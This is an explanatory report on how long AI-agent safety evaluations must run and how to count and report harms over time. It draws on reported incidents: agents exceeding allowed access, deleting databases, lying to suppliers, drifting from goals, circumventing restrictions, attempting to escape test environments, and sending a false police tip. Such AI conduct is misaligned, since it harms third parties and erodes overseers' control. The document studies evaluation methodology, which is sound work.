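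The most informative experiments vary one measure of how long an agent has run and hold the others fixed. Arike and colleagues did this by removing the examples of past behavior while keeping the number of tokens the same. Chen did it by keeping the rule visible in a context that had not been shortened, though 5,900 tokens is too few to rule out effects of length in an agent that processes millions. For rules stated early in a run, the number of compactions currently looks like the best measure. For goal drift, it may be the number of times the agent has already acted on the wrong goal. Evaluators can test these possibilities later if they log the time, steps, tokens, context length and compactions for every harm.

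### Which harms follow which pattern

The direction depends on the kind of harm, and the evidence is uneven:

| Kind of harm | Pattern | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a company rule stated early on | Rises with compactions, then probably levels off | Good: controlled tests on several models |
| Breaking a basic safety norm | Little change after one compaction | Moderate: only four tasks |
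| Pursuing the wrong goal | Rose in older models; flat in most newer ones unless they inherited a bad history | Moderate: mostly one simulated fund |
| Failure of a business | Early and late in older models; no visible decline over a simulated year in the best new ones | Moderate: few runs, and some models recognize the test |
| Giving in to customers | Fell over months in Anthropic's shop | Weak: the model, tools and customers also changed |
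| Lying to suppliers | Occurs both early and late | Examples only, with no rate |

Even for the same kind of harm, the trend over a run can differ between models. In Emergence World, the number of crimes rose almost steadily among Gemini agents, while Claude agents committed none.

The deleted databases at PocketOS and Replit show that agents can cause irreversible harm, but not whether such harm is more likely in the first hour of a run or the thousandth. Calculating a rate would require the running time of each agent that deleted something and of the many comparable agents that did not. Without the second group, a cluster of early incidents could mean only that most agents run for a short time.

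## How long an evaluation must run

The length of a good test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An operator who will use an agent for thirty days mainly wants to know how much harm to expect in that time. Someone choosing an agent that will run for years may care more about its long-run rate of harm. An evaluator worried that an agent will delete a hospital database needs an upper limit on how likely that is, even though it may never happen in a test.

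### Harm over a known period

If the operator plans to reset the agent after a known length of time, each test run should last exactly that long and start the way a real run will. The start-up phase then takes up the same share of the test as it will of a real run. The evaluator also doesn't need to know whether the agent settles, drifts, or gets worse before it gets better.

What remains is to choose the number of runs. If the number of harms per run has standard deviation s, the average over n runs has a typical error of s/√n. For the settling agent, the counts vary more than they would at a fixed rate, because some copies settle within an hour and others take three days. To measure the expected harm with a typical error of 20%, an evaluator needs:

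| Time between resets | Expected harms per run | Runs needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.72 | 44 | 1,056 |
| 1 week | 1.30 | 33 | 5,544 |
| 30 days | 2.40 | 15 | 10,800 |

Copies can run at the same time, so the last test takes thirty days rather than fifteen months.

An evaluator can stop some copies early, because much of the uncertainty comes from the first few days, which take little time to repeat. Suppose the evaluator runs 26 copies for 100 hours and then keeps nine of them going to hour 720. The evaluator can then add the average for the first 100 hours across all 26 copies to the average for the other 620 hours across the nine. This gives a slightly more precise answer than 15 full runs, and takes 8,180 hours instead of 10,800. The evaluator has to pick the nine at random, because keeping the best-behaved copies could make the later hours look too safe.

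### The long-run rate

The settling agent has a relaxation time of 20 hours, so the effect of start-up on its rate of harm falls to 1% of its initial size after 20 × ln 100 ≈ 92 hours. This suggests a test of about that length, though it may not be long enough.

An average over all the data includes the harms from the first hours, so the start-up surplus of 0.96 harms adds 0.96/T to the average over T hours. This addition falls to 10% of the long-run rate of 0.002 harms an hour when T reaches 4,800 hours, or 200 days.

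Discarding the first 92 hours removes 99% of the surplus and leaves 0.0096 harms. About 48 more hours then reduce the bias to the same 10%, so the whole test takes 140 hours instead of 4,800.

Those 140 hours take care of the bias but not of chance. In 48 hours a settled agent causes about 0.1 harms, so nine tests in ten would find none. An estimate based on n random harms has a typical error of about 1/√n, so a 10% error takes 100 harms, or 50,000 hours after the warm-up. An evaluator can divide those hours among several copies, each of which needs its own 92-hour warm-up:

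| Copies | Length of each run | Total hours | Bias from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 50,092 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 212 days | 50,920 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 25 days | 59,200 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 142,000 | 9% |

A hundred copies cost only 18% more than one and finish in under a month, but a thousand cost nearly three times as much as one and give a more biased estimate. *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation* reaches a similar conclusion for standard models of queues that start empty. In those models, one long run is efficient and a moderate number of runs is about equally good. The analysis rules out only large numbers of very short runs.

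All of this assumes the evaluator knows the relaxation time is 20 hours. If it were really 200 hours, discarding 92 hours would leave 63% of the surplus in the data.

### A harm that never occurs in the test

Suppose 300 ten-hour runs produce no harm. If an agent causes harms at random, at an average rate of r an hour, the probability of seeing none in H hours is e^(−rH), which falls to 5% when rH = ln 20, or about 3. A harm-free test of H hours therefore gives an upper limit of about 3/H on the rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 300 runs total 3,000 hours, so the limit is about 0.001 harms an hour.

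That limit applies to the average rate over the first ten hours of a run. It says nothing about hour 200, because no run got that far. An agent that is harmless for 100 hours and then causes a harm every ten hours would pass all 300 tests. The evaluator could have spent the same 3,000 hours on longer runs, with these limits if no harm occurred:

| | Hours 0 to 10 | Hours 190 to 200 | Average over 200 hours |
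|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs of 10 hours | 0.001 | No limit | No limit |
| 15 runs of 200 hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The longer runs cover more of the agent's deployment, but they are twenty times less precise about the first ten hours. In a simulated workplace, the evaluator can partly get around this by saving 15 agents at hour 190 and starting 20 copies of each from there. This gives 300 late runs and takes 5,850 hours in total. But the 300 runs share only 15 histories, so if one agent has unusually good notes, all 20 of its copies may be safe because of them.

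Repeated tasks cause the same problem. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the task largely determines whether the agent does harm, the test contains about 30 independent observations. The limit on the share of harmful tasks is then about 10%, not 1%.

Even a valid limit may not be very reassuring. If each agent caused 0.001 harms an hour, 1,000 agents would cause ten harms in their first ten hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 harm-free hours, or 34 years of operation. A single harm in that time would raise the limit by more than half, from 3/H to 4.7/H.

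### Estimating the length in advance

It helps to know roughly how long a test will take before paying for it. Whitt (1989), in *Simulation run length planning*, suggested replacing the real system with a simpler Markov model that an analyst can solve on paper. The model supplies V and B, the numbers that determined the random error and the bias in the earlier calculation for Grassmann's queue. To get a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus a fraction ε of the mean α, the run has to last

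t = 3.84V/(εα)².

For Grassmann's queue, where V is about 170 and α is 2.966, an interval of plus or minus 10% requires a run of about 7,400 minutes. By then the bias from the empty start is about 0.1% of the mean.

The required length rises steeply as a system approaches the limit of what it can handle. Suppose an agent answers messages that arrive at random, takes one minute over each on average (with exponentially distributed times), and never turns any away. If the load is ρ, the average number of messages in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ) and V is 2ρ(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)⁴. Putting these into the formula gives

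t = 7.68(1 + ρ)/[ρ(1 − ρ)²ε²].

| Load | Average messages in the system | Run needed for ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 days |
| 0.8 | 4 | 30 days |
| 0.9 | 9 | 113 days |
| 0.95 | 19 | 438 days |
| 0.99 | 99 | 29 years |

A busy agent needs a long test because its backlog changes very slowly. A typical backlog is about 1/(1 − ρ) messages, and the agent has spare capacity to clear only 1 − ρ messages a minute. Clearing the backlog therefore takes about 1/(1 − ρ)² minutes, and until then the evaluator keeps observing roughly the same backlog. If the spare capacity is halved, the test must be about four times as long.

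*Planning Queueing Simulations* derives such formulas from the behavior of queues near saturation, where the backlog moves like a randomly drifting particle that can't go below zero. It suggests that the formulas can even help an analyst decide "whether to conduct the experiment at all." Rossetti and Delaney (1995), in *Control of Initialization Bias in Queueing Simulations Using Queueing Approximations*, cite Whitt's figure of about 13.5 million observations for a 1% error at a load of 0.9. Simulating that many took 25 hours on their computer. An agent that answered one message a minute would need almost 26 years to produce as many.

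A test that is too short also tends to underestimate the agent's backlog if the inbox starts empty. *Queueing Simulation in Heavy Traffic* finds that such negative bias is a serious problem near saturation, when work arrives almost as fast as the system can handle it.

Many real systems are easier to test than this. In *How hard are steady-state queueing simulations?*, Ni and Henderson (2015) point to queues in which customers give up if the wait is too long, which limits the backlog. Grassmann's queue, which turns customers away when ten are present, needs only about a sixth as much time as an unlimited queue with the same load of 0.8.

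To improve estimates from short runs, Rossetti and Delaney chose how much early data to delete partly by comparing the average of the remaining data with a mean predicted by a formula. In runs of 10,000 customers with a true average wait of 16.2, keeping all the data gave an estimate of 14.85. Their rule gave 15.97 even when the prediction was 20% too low, and 16.34 when it was 20% too high. But in a wider set of experiments, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean only 63% of the time, compared with 87% when they kept all the data. Evaluators of agents have no comparable formula for the rate of harm. Formulas for backlogs are useful mainly when delay causes the harm, as when nobody answers an urgent message.

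### Measuring how fast a run forgets

An evaluator has to know the relaxation time to discard the right amount of data, and can often find it only from the run itself. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) worked out how to do this for a Markov chain in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*. They also estimated the mixing time, which is how long it takes, from any starting state, for the probability of every event to come within 25 percentage points of its steady-state value.

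Their results apply to reversible chains. A chain is reversible if a film of its steady-state behavior would look the same played backwards. For these chains,

(t_relax − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ t_relax ln(4/π\*),

where π\* is the long-run share of time spent in the rarest state. The agent with two habits has a relaxation time of 500 hours and spends half its time in each habit, so its mixing time must lie between 346 and 1,040 hours. The exact figure is 347.

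In outline, the analyst counts how often each state follows each other state, turns the counts into a table of probabilities, and computes the table's second eigenvalue, λ. The relaxation time is 1/(1 − |λ|). Hsu and colleagues also give a confidence interval that can be computed from the run's data alone. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the run.

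Measuring the relaxation time can still take very long. The agent with two habits has a relaxation time of three weeks and switches habits once every 1,000 hours on average. An estimate based on k switches has a typical error of about 1/√k, so getting within 25% takes 16 switches, or 16,000 hours (22 months) of operation.

An evaluation may also have to run longer when the agent has more states. Hsu and colleagues proved that for some chains with d states, no method can be reliably accurate with fewer than about d × log d × t_relax steps, because the run may have to visit every state about log d × t_relax times. For an agent with 1,000 states, a relaxation time of 20 hours and one step per hour, this minimum would be about 138,000 hours, or almost 16 years, ignoring a constant factor.

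Any method can fail if the run never visits one of the agent's states. Suppose agent A settles in 20 hours and stays settled. Agent B behaves identically, except that once every 10,000 hours on average it begins to treat old approvals as permanent permission, and then takes 5,000 hours on average to stop. In the long run B spends a third of its time in this condition, and its relaxation time is about 3,300 hours. Yet in 90% of 1,000-hour tests, B never enters this condition. Nothing in those records distinguishes B from A, so a diagnostic calculated from one of them must give the same answer for both agents and will be wrong about at least one.

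Statistical theory handles unvisited states by assuming that the analyst has a complete list of states. In Wolfer (2019), *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, the error limit depends on the number of visits to the least-visited state. If that number is zero, the limit is undefined, so the analyst knows that the run was too short. An evaluator of agents has no such list, and so can't tell when a run has missed a condition that nobody has thought of.

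Wolfer's method does remove the requirement that the chain be reversible. Agents are probably not reversible. For example, the AgingBench notebook lost 86 notes in one update, so in reverse it would gain 86 notes at once. Wolfer and Kontorovich had already extended the estimation of relaxation times to non-reversible chains by examining them forwards and backwards. But when there are many states, even an exact relaxation time may leave the mixing time very uncertain. Wolfer instead compares the probabilities some steps after each possible pair of starts and uses the largest difference, which determines the mixing time to within a factor of about five.

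### What goes wrong with agents

These methods apply to language-model agents only by weak analogy, because an agent's full state is enormous and partly hidden. To get a manageable table, an evaluator has to group the possible states into a few categories, which can hide the slowest changes.

For example, suppose the agent with two habits makes a mistake in 10% of hours when it is careful and 50% when it is careless. The evaluator can't see the habit and records only whether each hour contained a mistake. In a very long record, the chance of a mistake is 43% in the hour after a mistake and 24% in the hour after one without a mistake. The second eigenvalue of the transition table built from this record is the difference between those two probabilities, 0.19, which implies a relaxation time of 1.2 hours, although the true relaxation time is 500 hours.

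An evaluator can partly check for this by repeating the estimate with only every second observation, every fourth, and so on, as Hsu and colleagues do to improve their estimates. If the record captured the whole state, the estimated relaxation time would be the same at every spacing, apart from chance. Here it rises from 1.2 hours with hourly data to 54 hours with every hundredth observation and 189 hours with every five-hundredth. This rise suggests that the categories leave out something that changes slowly, although the evaluator needs a long record to see the rise.

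Hsu and colleagues note that many of the difficulties of analyzing a single run disappear if the analyst can restart the chain from any chosen state. Evaluators can do this in a simulated workplace, though not in a real shop. They can save the agent's memory, files and workplace, start many copies from each saved condition, and compare the copies a day or a week later. This avoids waiting months for the agent to return to a known condition, but it doesn't reveal unknown ones.

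### One long run or several

Statisticians have argued since 1992 about whether to use one long run or several. In *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer (1992) argued for basing all conclusions on one long run, while Gelman and Rubin's R-hat required several. One long run needs only one warm-up and gets furthest into the process, but it can get stuck without any visible sign.

For the agent with two habits, the choice of starts matters a lot. Suppose an evaluator has 60 days of running time. A single 60-day run has a 24% chance of showing only one habit. Four 15-day runs that all start careful have the same 24% chance, because the total time in which the agent could switch is the same. If each run instead starts in a randomly chosen habit, the chance falls to 3%, and if the evaluator starts two runs in each habit, it falls to zero. But 15-day runs would miss anything that first happens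 on day 40.

*For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) recommends several runs and notes that a modern laptop can typically handle four or eight at once. As a starting point, it suggests treating roughly the first half of each run as a warm-up and using only the second half for the estimate. *Nested R-hat* (2021) considers thousands of short runs on graphics processors and warns that more runs do not generally allow a shorter warm-up.

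For agents, a few long runs from very different starts seem to be the best compromise. An evaluator who can do only one run should make it long and report which start it used.

### Work that comes in long blocks

An agent may take a long time to show its average behavior because its work changes slowly. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) proved that for a broad class of reinforcement learning problems, this time, called the mixing time, grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. A test of any fixed length therefore eventually becomes too short as the problem grows.

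The researchers also measured how many steps it took for the average reward to come close to its long-run value. They took programs already trained to play seven Atari games and switched between the games at random after a fixed number of steps. With 10,000 steps per game, estimating the long-run average reward to within 30% took more than 70,000 steps. The required time grew in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent on each.

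Researchers commonly train programs on six games for 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues extrapolated that the average reward in this set-up would take about 5 billion steps to come within 10% of its long-run value and 15 billion to come within 5%. Even the 5 billion steps are about 17 times the 300 million needed to play every game once.

If the same ratio held for an office agent with six kinds of work, each lasting a month, reducing the error to 10% would take more than eight years of testing. The ratio depends on how much the results differ between tasks, so it could be quite different for harm. But an agent that does tax returns in April and stocktaking in December needs more than a three-month test. The evaluator can save time by testing each kind of work separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs. This works in Atari because one game doesn't affect the next,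 but it may fail for an agent whose notes from April still affect what it does in December.

### Token budgets

Many evaluations limit how many tokens an agent may process rather than how many hours it may run, and this limit strongly affects the results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models at several token budgets. Raising the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

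Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. About 8% of its shorter cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because agents have little chance to check their own answers there.

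AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when it gets more tokens. This is a sensible test for capability, but it can't show whether the agent's behavior has settled. A longer budget can raise the success rate just by giving the agent time to finish, even if it works the same way throughout. If a task takes 200 steps and the test stops after 100, the agent can't finish, however good it is. Such a run is censored, meaning that observation ended before the event had time to occur, and the evaluator shouldn't count it as a failure of the agent.

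A longer run is more likely to include a harm even if the agent does not become more dangerous as it runs. Suppose an agent causes an average of one harm per 100 million tokens, at a constant rate. The chance of at least one harm is 2.5% in a run of 2.5 million tokens and 39% in a run of 50 million. An agent's behavior can also keep changing after its success rate levels off, for instance because a later compaction drops a safety rule.

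An evaluator can separate start-up behavior from long-run behavior by letting an agent run for up to 50 million tokens and comparing harms per million tokens early and late in the same runs. Ideally, the tasks would be similar, since the longest runs probably contain the hardest ones. A second group of runs, limited to 2.5 million tokens, shows whether the limit itself changes early behavior, which it might if the agent knows about it.

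Harm can also depend on capability. A model that needs 30 million tokens to find a way around a restriction will look safe in any test that stops at 10 million, so the test should match the token budget of the real deployment as well as its length in hours.

### When to stop

Simulation has automatic procedures for deciding when a run is long enough. *Simulation Run Length Control in the Presence of an Initial Transient* examines one that combines a test for start-up effects with an estimate of the random error, and aims for a confidence interval of a width chosen in advance. Something similar could work for agents, with additional checks because their states are hidden:

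1. Before the test, write down the quantity to measure, the deployment horizon, the times of any resets, the token budget, the precision needed and the maximum number of hours available.
2. If full-length runs are affordable, run enough copies to the deployment horizon or the next reset. Don't stop earlier because nothing has happened.
3. To estimate a long-run rate, start at least two runs from each of several very different conditions. Make the first stage long enough to include events that might change behavior, such as several compactions.
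4. At the end of the stage, check that R-hat is close to 1, that MSER-5 puts the cut-off in the first half of the data, and that the run is at least 50 times as long as the estimated relaxation time. Also check that this estimate doesn't rise when the observations are further apart. If any check fails, continue the same runs until they are twice as long and check again.
5. When every check passes, discard the warm-up and calculate the confidence interval. If it is too wide, or the remaining data contain fewer than about 20 harms, keep going.
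6. If the hours run out first, claim nothing about the long-run rate. The results still give a rate, or an upper limit, for the hours that the test covered.

The factor of 50 and the minimum of 20 harms are rules of thumb. An evaluator who expects very few harms should instead plan to calculate an upper limit using the rule of three.

Checking each time the running time doubles, rather than every day, gives the test fewer chances to pass by luck. A run checked at 100 hours and at each doubling up to 3,200 has only six checks. Repeated attempts also undermine the rule of three. An agent that causes 0.001 harms an hour has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without one. But if the evaluator restarts the clock after every harm and waits for 3,000 clean hours in a row, the agent will eventually pass, after about 19,000 hours on average. The evaluator therefore has to fix the total number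 of hours in advance and count every harm in them.

An operator can also limit each run to the length of the longest test. If that test lasted 200 hours, resetting the agent every 200 hours keeps it from running longer than anyone has observed. For the settling agent, this would raise the expected harms in 720 hours from 2.4 to 5.3, because there would be four start-up phases instead of one. The operator may accept this increase in expected harms if it has no evidence about what the agent does after hour 200.

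## How to report harms that occur early in a deployment

Once a test is over, the evaluator has to turn the results into a few numbers that an operator can use. If the agent's rate of harm changes, one number is not enough. This is what the settling agent does on average in a 30-day run:

| Period | Expected harms | Harms per 1,000 agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.72 | 30 |
| Days 2 to 7 | 0.58 | 4.0 |
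| Days 8 to 30 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| All 30 days | 2.40 | 3.3 |

Day 1 makes up 3% of the month but accounts for 30% of the expected harm. The long-run rate underestimates the month's total, predicting 1.44 harms. The 30-day average gives the right total but spreads it evenly across the days, so it predicts 0.08 harms on day 1, a ninth of the true figure.

### What each measure counts

The simplest measure is the share of runs with any harm, which counts a run with one harm the same as a run with ten. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 35%. The share depends on how long the runs last. For the settling agent, it is 47%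 after one day, 64% after a week and 88% after 30 days.

Harms per agent-hour, the total number of harms divided by the total running time, accounts for repeated harms and different run lengths, but it can mislead when the rate changes during a run. Daily resets multiply the settling agent's harms by nine, so two companies could publish rates nine times apart for the same agent if only one of them resets it daily.

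Calculating the rate separately for each period, as in the table above, avoids this problem, but each rate is based on fewer harms. The later rates also describe only the runs that lasted that long, which may be the ones where the agent behaved better.

Cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has had at least one harm by a given time, accounting for runs that end before any harm occurs. It counts only the first harm in each run, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that causes a single harm on day 1 from one that causes a harm on day 1 and forty more by day 30.

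The mean cumulative count is the expected number of harms per run by a given time, including repeats. For the settling agent, it is the running total of the expected harms in the first table and reaches 2.40 after 30 days. This is usually the most useful figure for an operator planning a deployment, though it can hide large differences between runs. An average of 2.4 could come from a hundred runs with two or three harms each, or from 99 harmless runs and one with 240.

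### Ten runs of unequal length

Suppose a company tests ten copies of an agent that handles refunds. It plans to run each for 30 days and counts a harm whenever a customer loses money. It starts two copies late, so they have run for only ten days when it writes its report.

| Run | Days with a harm | Last day observed | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | Planned end |
| 2 | 1, 4, 20 | 30 | Planned end |
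| 3 | 2 | 2 | Operator stopped it after the harm |
| 4 | None | 3 | Agent corrupted its own files and could not continue |
| 5 | None | 5 | Operator stopped it for ignoring instructions |
| 6 | None | 10 | Still running when the company wrote its report |
| 7 | None | 10 | Still running when the company wrote its report |
| 8 | 12 | 30 | Planned end |
| 9 | 25 | 30 | Planned end |
| 10 | None | 30 | Planned end |

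Five of the ten runs had a harm, so the simple share is 50%. This underestimates the 30-day share because it treats the two censored runs, 6 and 7, as if they were certain to stay harmless for another 20 days.

Runs 4 and 5 are different. They ended for good, and a run that has ended can't harm a customer later. Statisticians call such an ending a competing event, because it happens instead of the event of interest. The Aalen–Johansen estimator of cumulative incidence handles both kinds of run. On each day with a first harm, it multiplies the chance of reaching that day still running and harmless by the share of such runs that have their first harm that day:

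| Day | What happened | Harmless runs under observation | Chance of getting this far | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two first harms | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | One first harm | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Run 4 collapsed | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | Operator stopped run 5 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | Observation of runs 6 and 7 ended | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | One first harm | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
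| 25 | One first harm | 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The total is 63%, and a shorter calculation gives the same answer. Three runs that had not yet had a harm continued past day 10, and two of them later had one. If runs 6 and 7 each have the same two-thirds chance of a later harm, the expected number of runs with a harm is 5 + 2 × 2/3 = 6.33 out of ten.

The better-known Kaplan–Meier estimator treats runs 4 and 5 as censored too. In effect, it gives each of them a two-thirds chance of a later harm, although neither was still running. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 77%.

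For repeated harms, the calculation uses every harm and every run still going. The five runs under observation after day 10 had three more harms, an average of 0.6 per run. Adding 0.6 for each of runs 6 and 7 raises the total from 7 harms to 8.2, so the mean cumulative count is 0.82 harms per run.

The ten runs lasted 180 agent-days in total and averaged 0.039 harms per agent-day. The rate was 0.20 on day 1 (2 harms in 10 agent-days), 0.041 on days 2 to 7 (2 in 49) and 0.025 on days 8 to 30 (3 in 121).

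### What the SAVVY project found

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drug side effects, because patients join a trial at different times, leave early or die. *Baseline risk factors associated with immune related adverse events and atezolizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, treats death as a competing event because a patient who has died can't develop a reaction later.

The SAVVY project measured how much the choice of estimator matters in real trials. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. Nine drug companies and an academic trial center contributed 17 randomized trials, 12 of them in cancer, with 200 to 7,171 patients each. The trials covered 186 types of adverse event (a harm that occurs during treatment), and the median follow-up was 927 days. Each organization ran the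 same software on its own data and sent back only summary results, so nobody had to share patients' records.

Nobody knows the true risk in a real trial, so the project used the Aalen–Johansen estimate as the benchmark. One minus Kaplan–Meier averaged 1.2 times the benchmark and reached five times the benchmark in the worst case. The simple share of patients with an event had an average bias below 5%, but in the worst case it was a third of the benchmark. An earlier simulation study, in which the researchers knew the true risk, found that one minus Kaplan–Meier could be four times too high.

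These errors changed how common some side effects appeared to be. Under European guidelines, a side effect is "very common" if it affects at least 10% of patients and "common" if it affects between 1% and 10%. Of 86 side effects that were common according to the benchmark, Kaplan–Meier estimates put 14 in the "very common" category.

The errors don't reliably cancel when researchers compare two treatments. Kaplan–Meier understated the ratio of the two risks by up to a factor of four, and the simple share overstated it by up to a factor of three. On average, though, the simple share did about as well as the benchmark. Someone comparing two agents could make the same mistake if one collapses more often than the other.

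Rufibach and colleagues also looked at six guidelines on drug safety. All six acknowledged that patients' follow-up times vary, and four proposed Kaplan–Meier or a similar method, but none mentioned competing events.

SAVVY studied patients, so its results apply to agents only by analogy. In the trials, assuming a constant rate caused little error in the total risk over the period observed, as long as the analysis accounted for competing events. That result doesn't cover how the risk is distributed within the period. For the settling agent, a constant rate can give the right total for the month and still be badly wrong about day 1.

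The simple share did well on average partly because competing events had probably removed patients in many trials before they could be censored. If no run is censored, the simple share and the Aalen–Johansen estimate are identical. The company with ten agents could therefore avoid most of the statistics by waiting 20 more days for runs 6 and 7 to finish.

### Runs that end early

The days left in a planned run after an agent collapses are not evidence of safety, even though the agent causes no further harm. If the company counted runs 3, 4 and 5 as lasting the full 30 days, the total would rise from 180 agent-days to 260, and the rate of harm would appear to fall by 31%.

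Cumulative incidence avoids this error but can still make an agent that collapses often look safer than it is. Suppose two agents both have a 2% daily hazard rate for a first harm. Agent A never collapses, while agent B has a 10% daily hazard rate of collapse. Over 30 days, 45% of A's runs cause harm but only 16% of B's do. B's figure is lower because 81% of its runs collapse before causing any harm, even though each day it runs is as risky as a day of A's. The evaluator should report the share of runs that collapse alongside the share that cause harm. In Emergence World, for example, the GPT-5-mini agents committed very few crimes, but all of them died.

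Shutdowns by people or monitors are harder to classify. If an operator stops a run because the agent is ignoring instructions, that run was probably one of the riskier ones. Treating it as censored assumes that it would have behaved like the runs that continued, which is too optimistic.

How to count a run that a safeguard stopped depends on whether the safeguard will be there in deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Suppose a monitor like this stops 30 of 100 runs as the agent attempts a harmful action, and the other 70 runs are harmless. The rate of completed harm is zero, which is the figure that matters to a customer who will use the same monitor. A customer without the monitor should expect harm in about 30% of runs. The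 evaluator should therefore report blocked attempts and completed harms separately.

### Transect

To report harms by period, evaluators need to know when each one happened, which is hard when the record of a single run fills hundreds of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from AISI that places events in a run on a common timeline. Ordinary software extracts recorded facts, such as token use, messages from the operator and context compactions. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each point, using categories the evaluator defines in advance. A reviewer can click from each label to the original text.

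In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs, launched 79 sub-agents, received 57 messages from its human operator and went through eight compactions. The run began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions, during which the operator sent frequent messages. Only two of the outputs were mainly about forming hypotheses. A reviewer who averaged over the whole run would not see how different the beginning was from the rest.

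Readers may also infer causes from the timeline, but these need checking. A new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages and three of the eight compactions. However, the run had 129 phases, so if phase changes were scattered at random, about half of all three-step stretches would contain one. The counts therefore give no sign that messages or compactions triggered the changes. Pilditch and colleagues also warn against reading the counts as causal effects.

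An evaluator could use Transect to report early harms by adding a category for them and combining the exported tables from many runs. The timeline counts the agent's outputs, so the evaluator would need separate timestamps to calculate harms per hour. Because a model assigns the labels, people would also have to check a sample of them, particularly for severe harms. When Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each output five times, it gave the same label every time for about 82% of outputs, but a model can be consistently wrong.

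### Counting incidents without hours

Published rates of misbehavior often use a denominator that makes it impossible to separate early harms from late ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At exactly 0.01%, and with independent responses, about 63% of runs with 10,000 responses would include at least one circumvention. An operator also can't tell from the percentage whether to expect one in the first hour or the last.

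Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of a total of three real organizations. The report gives a clear total exposure, which many accounts of incidents lack. But it counts exposure in runs rather than hours and does not state how many hours into a run each attack began, so readers cannot calculate an hourly rate or tell whether longer runs were more dangerous.

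The report has more detail on detection. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24, a day after it began the review. It told the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access that included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, the rate was one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the original one in 47,000. The rate fell because the second search included many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, where such an incident may have been much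 less likely, not because the agents had become safer. A rate is more useful when its denominator includes only runs in which the harm could have happened.

The number of harms a company finds also depends on how much of the record it reviews. Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. If a company reviews a random tenth of its runs and finds two harms, its best estimate for all of its runs is about twenty.

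### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups other unwanted actions by its models into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data protected by a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around a tool's limits. These categories describe what the models did, but readers would need the same cases arranged by running time to learn when in a run such actions happen.

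The best-documented case shows what can and can't be calculated. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. While working on one page, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the time as 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ), 81 or 82 days after it was sent. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

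Here is how the case would fit into a report on early harms:

| Question | What the accounts give |
|---|---|
| How did the run start? | With a task and a list of forbidden actions, which did not include submitting forms |
| When did the harm occur? | Date and time, but not how long the agent had been running |
| How long did detection take? | 72 days |
| How many similar runs were there? | Not given by Bot Mutiny or in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) |
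| How severe was it? | A false statement to the police, with little practical effect |

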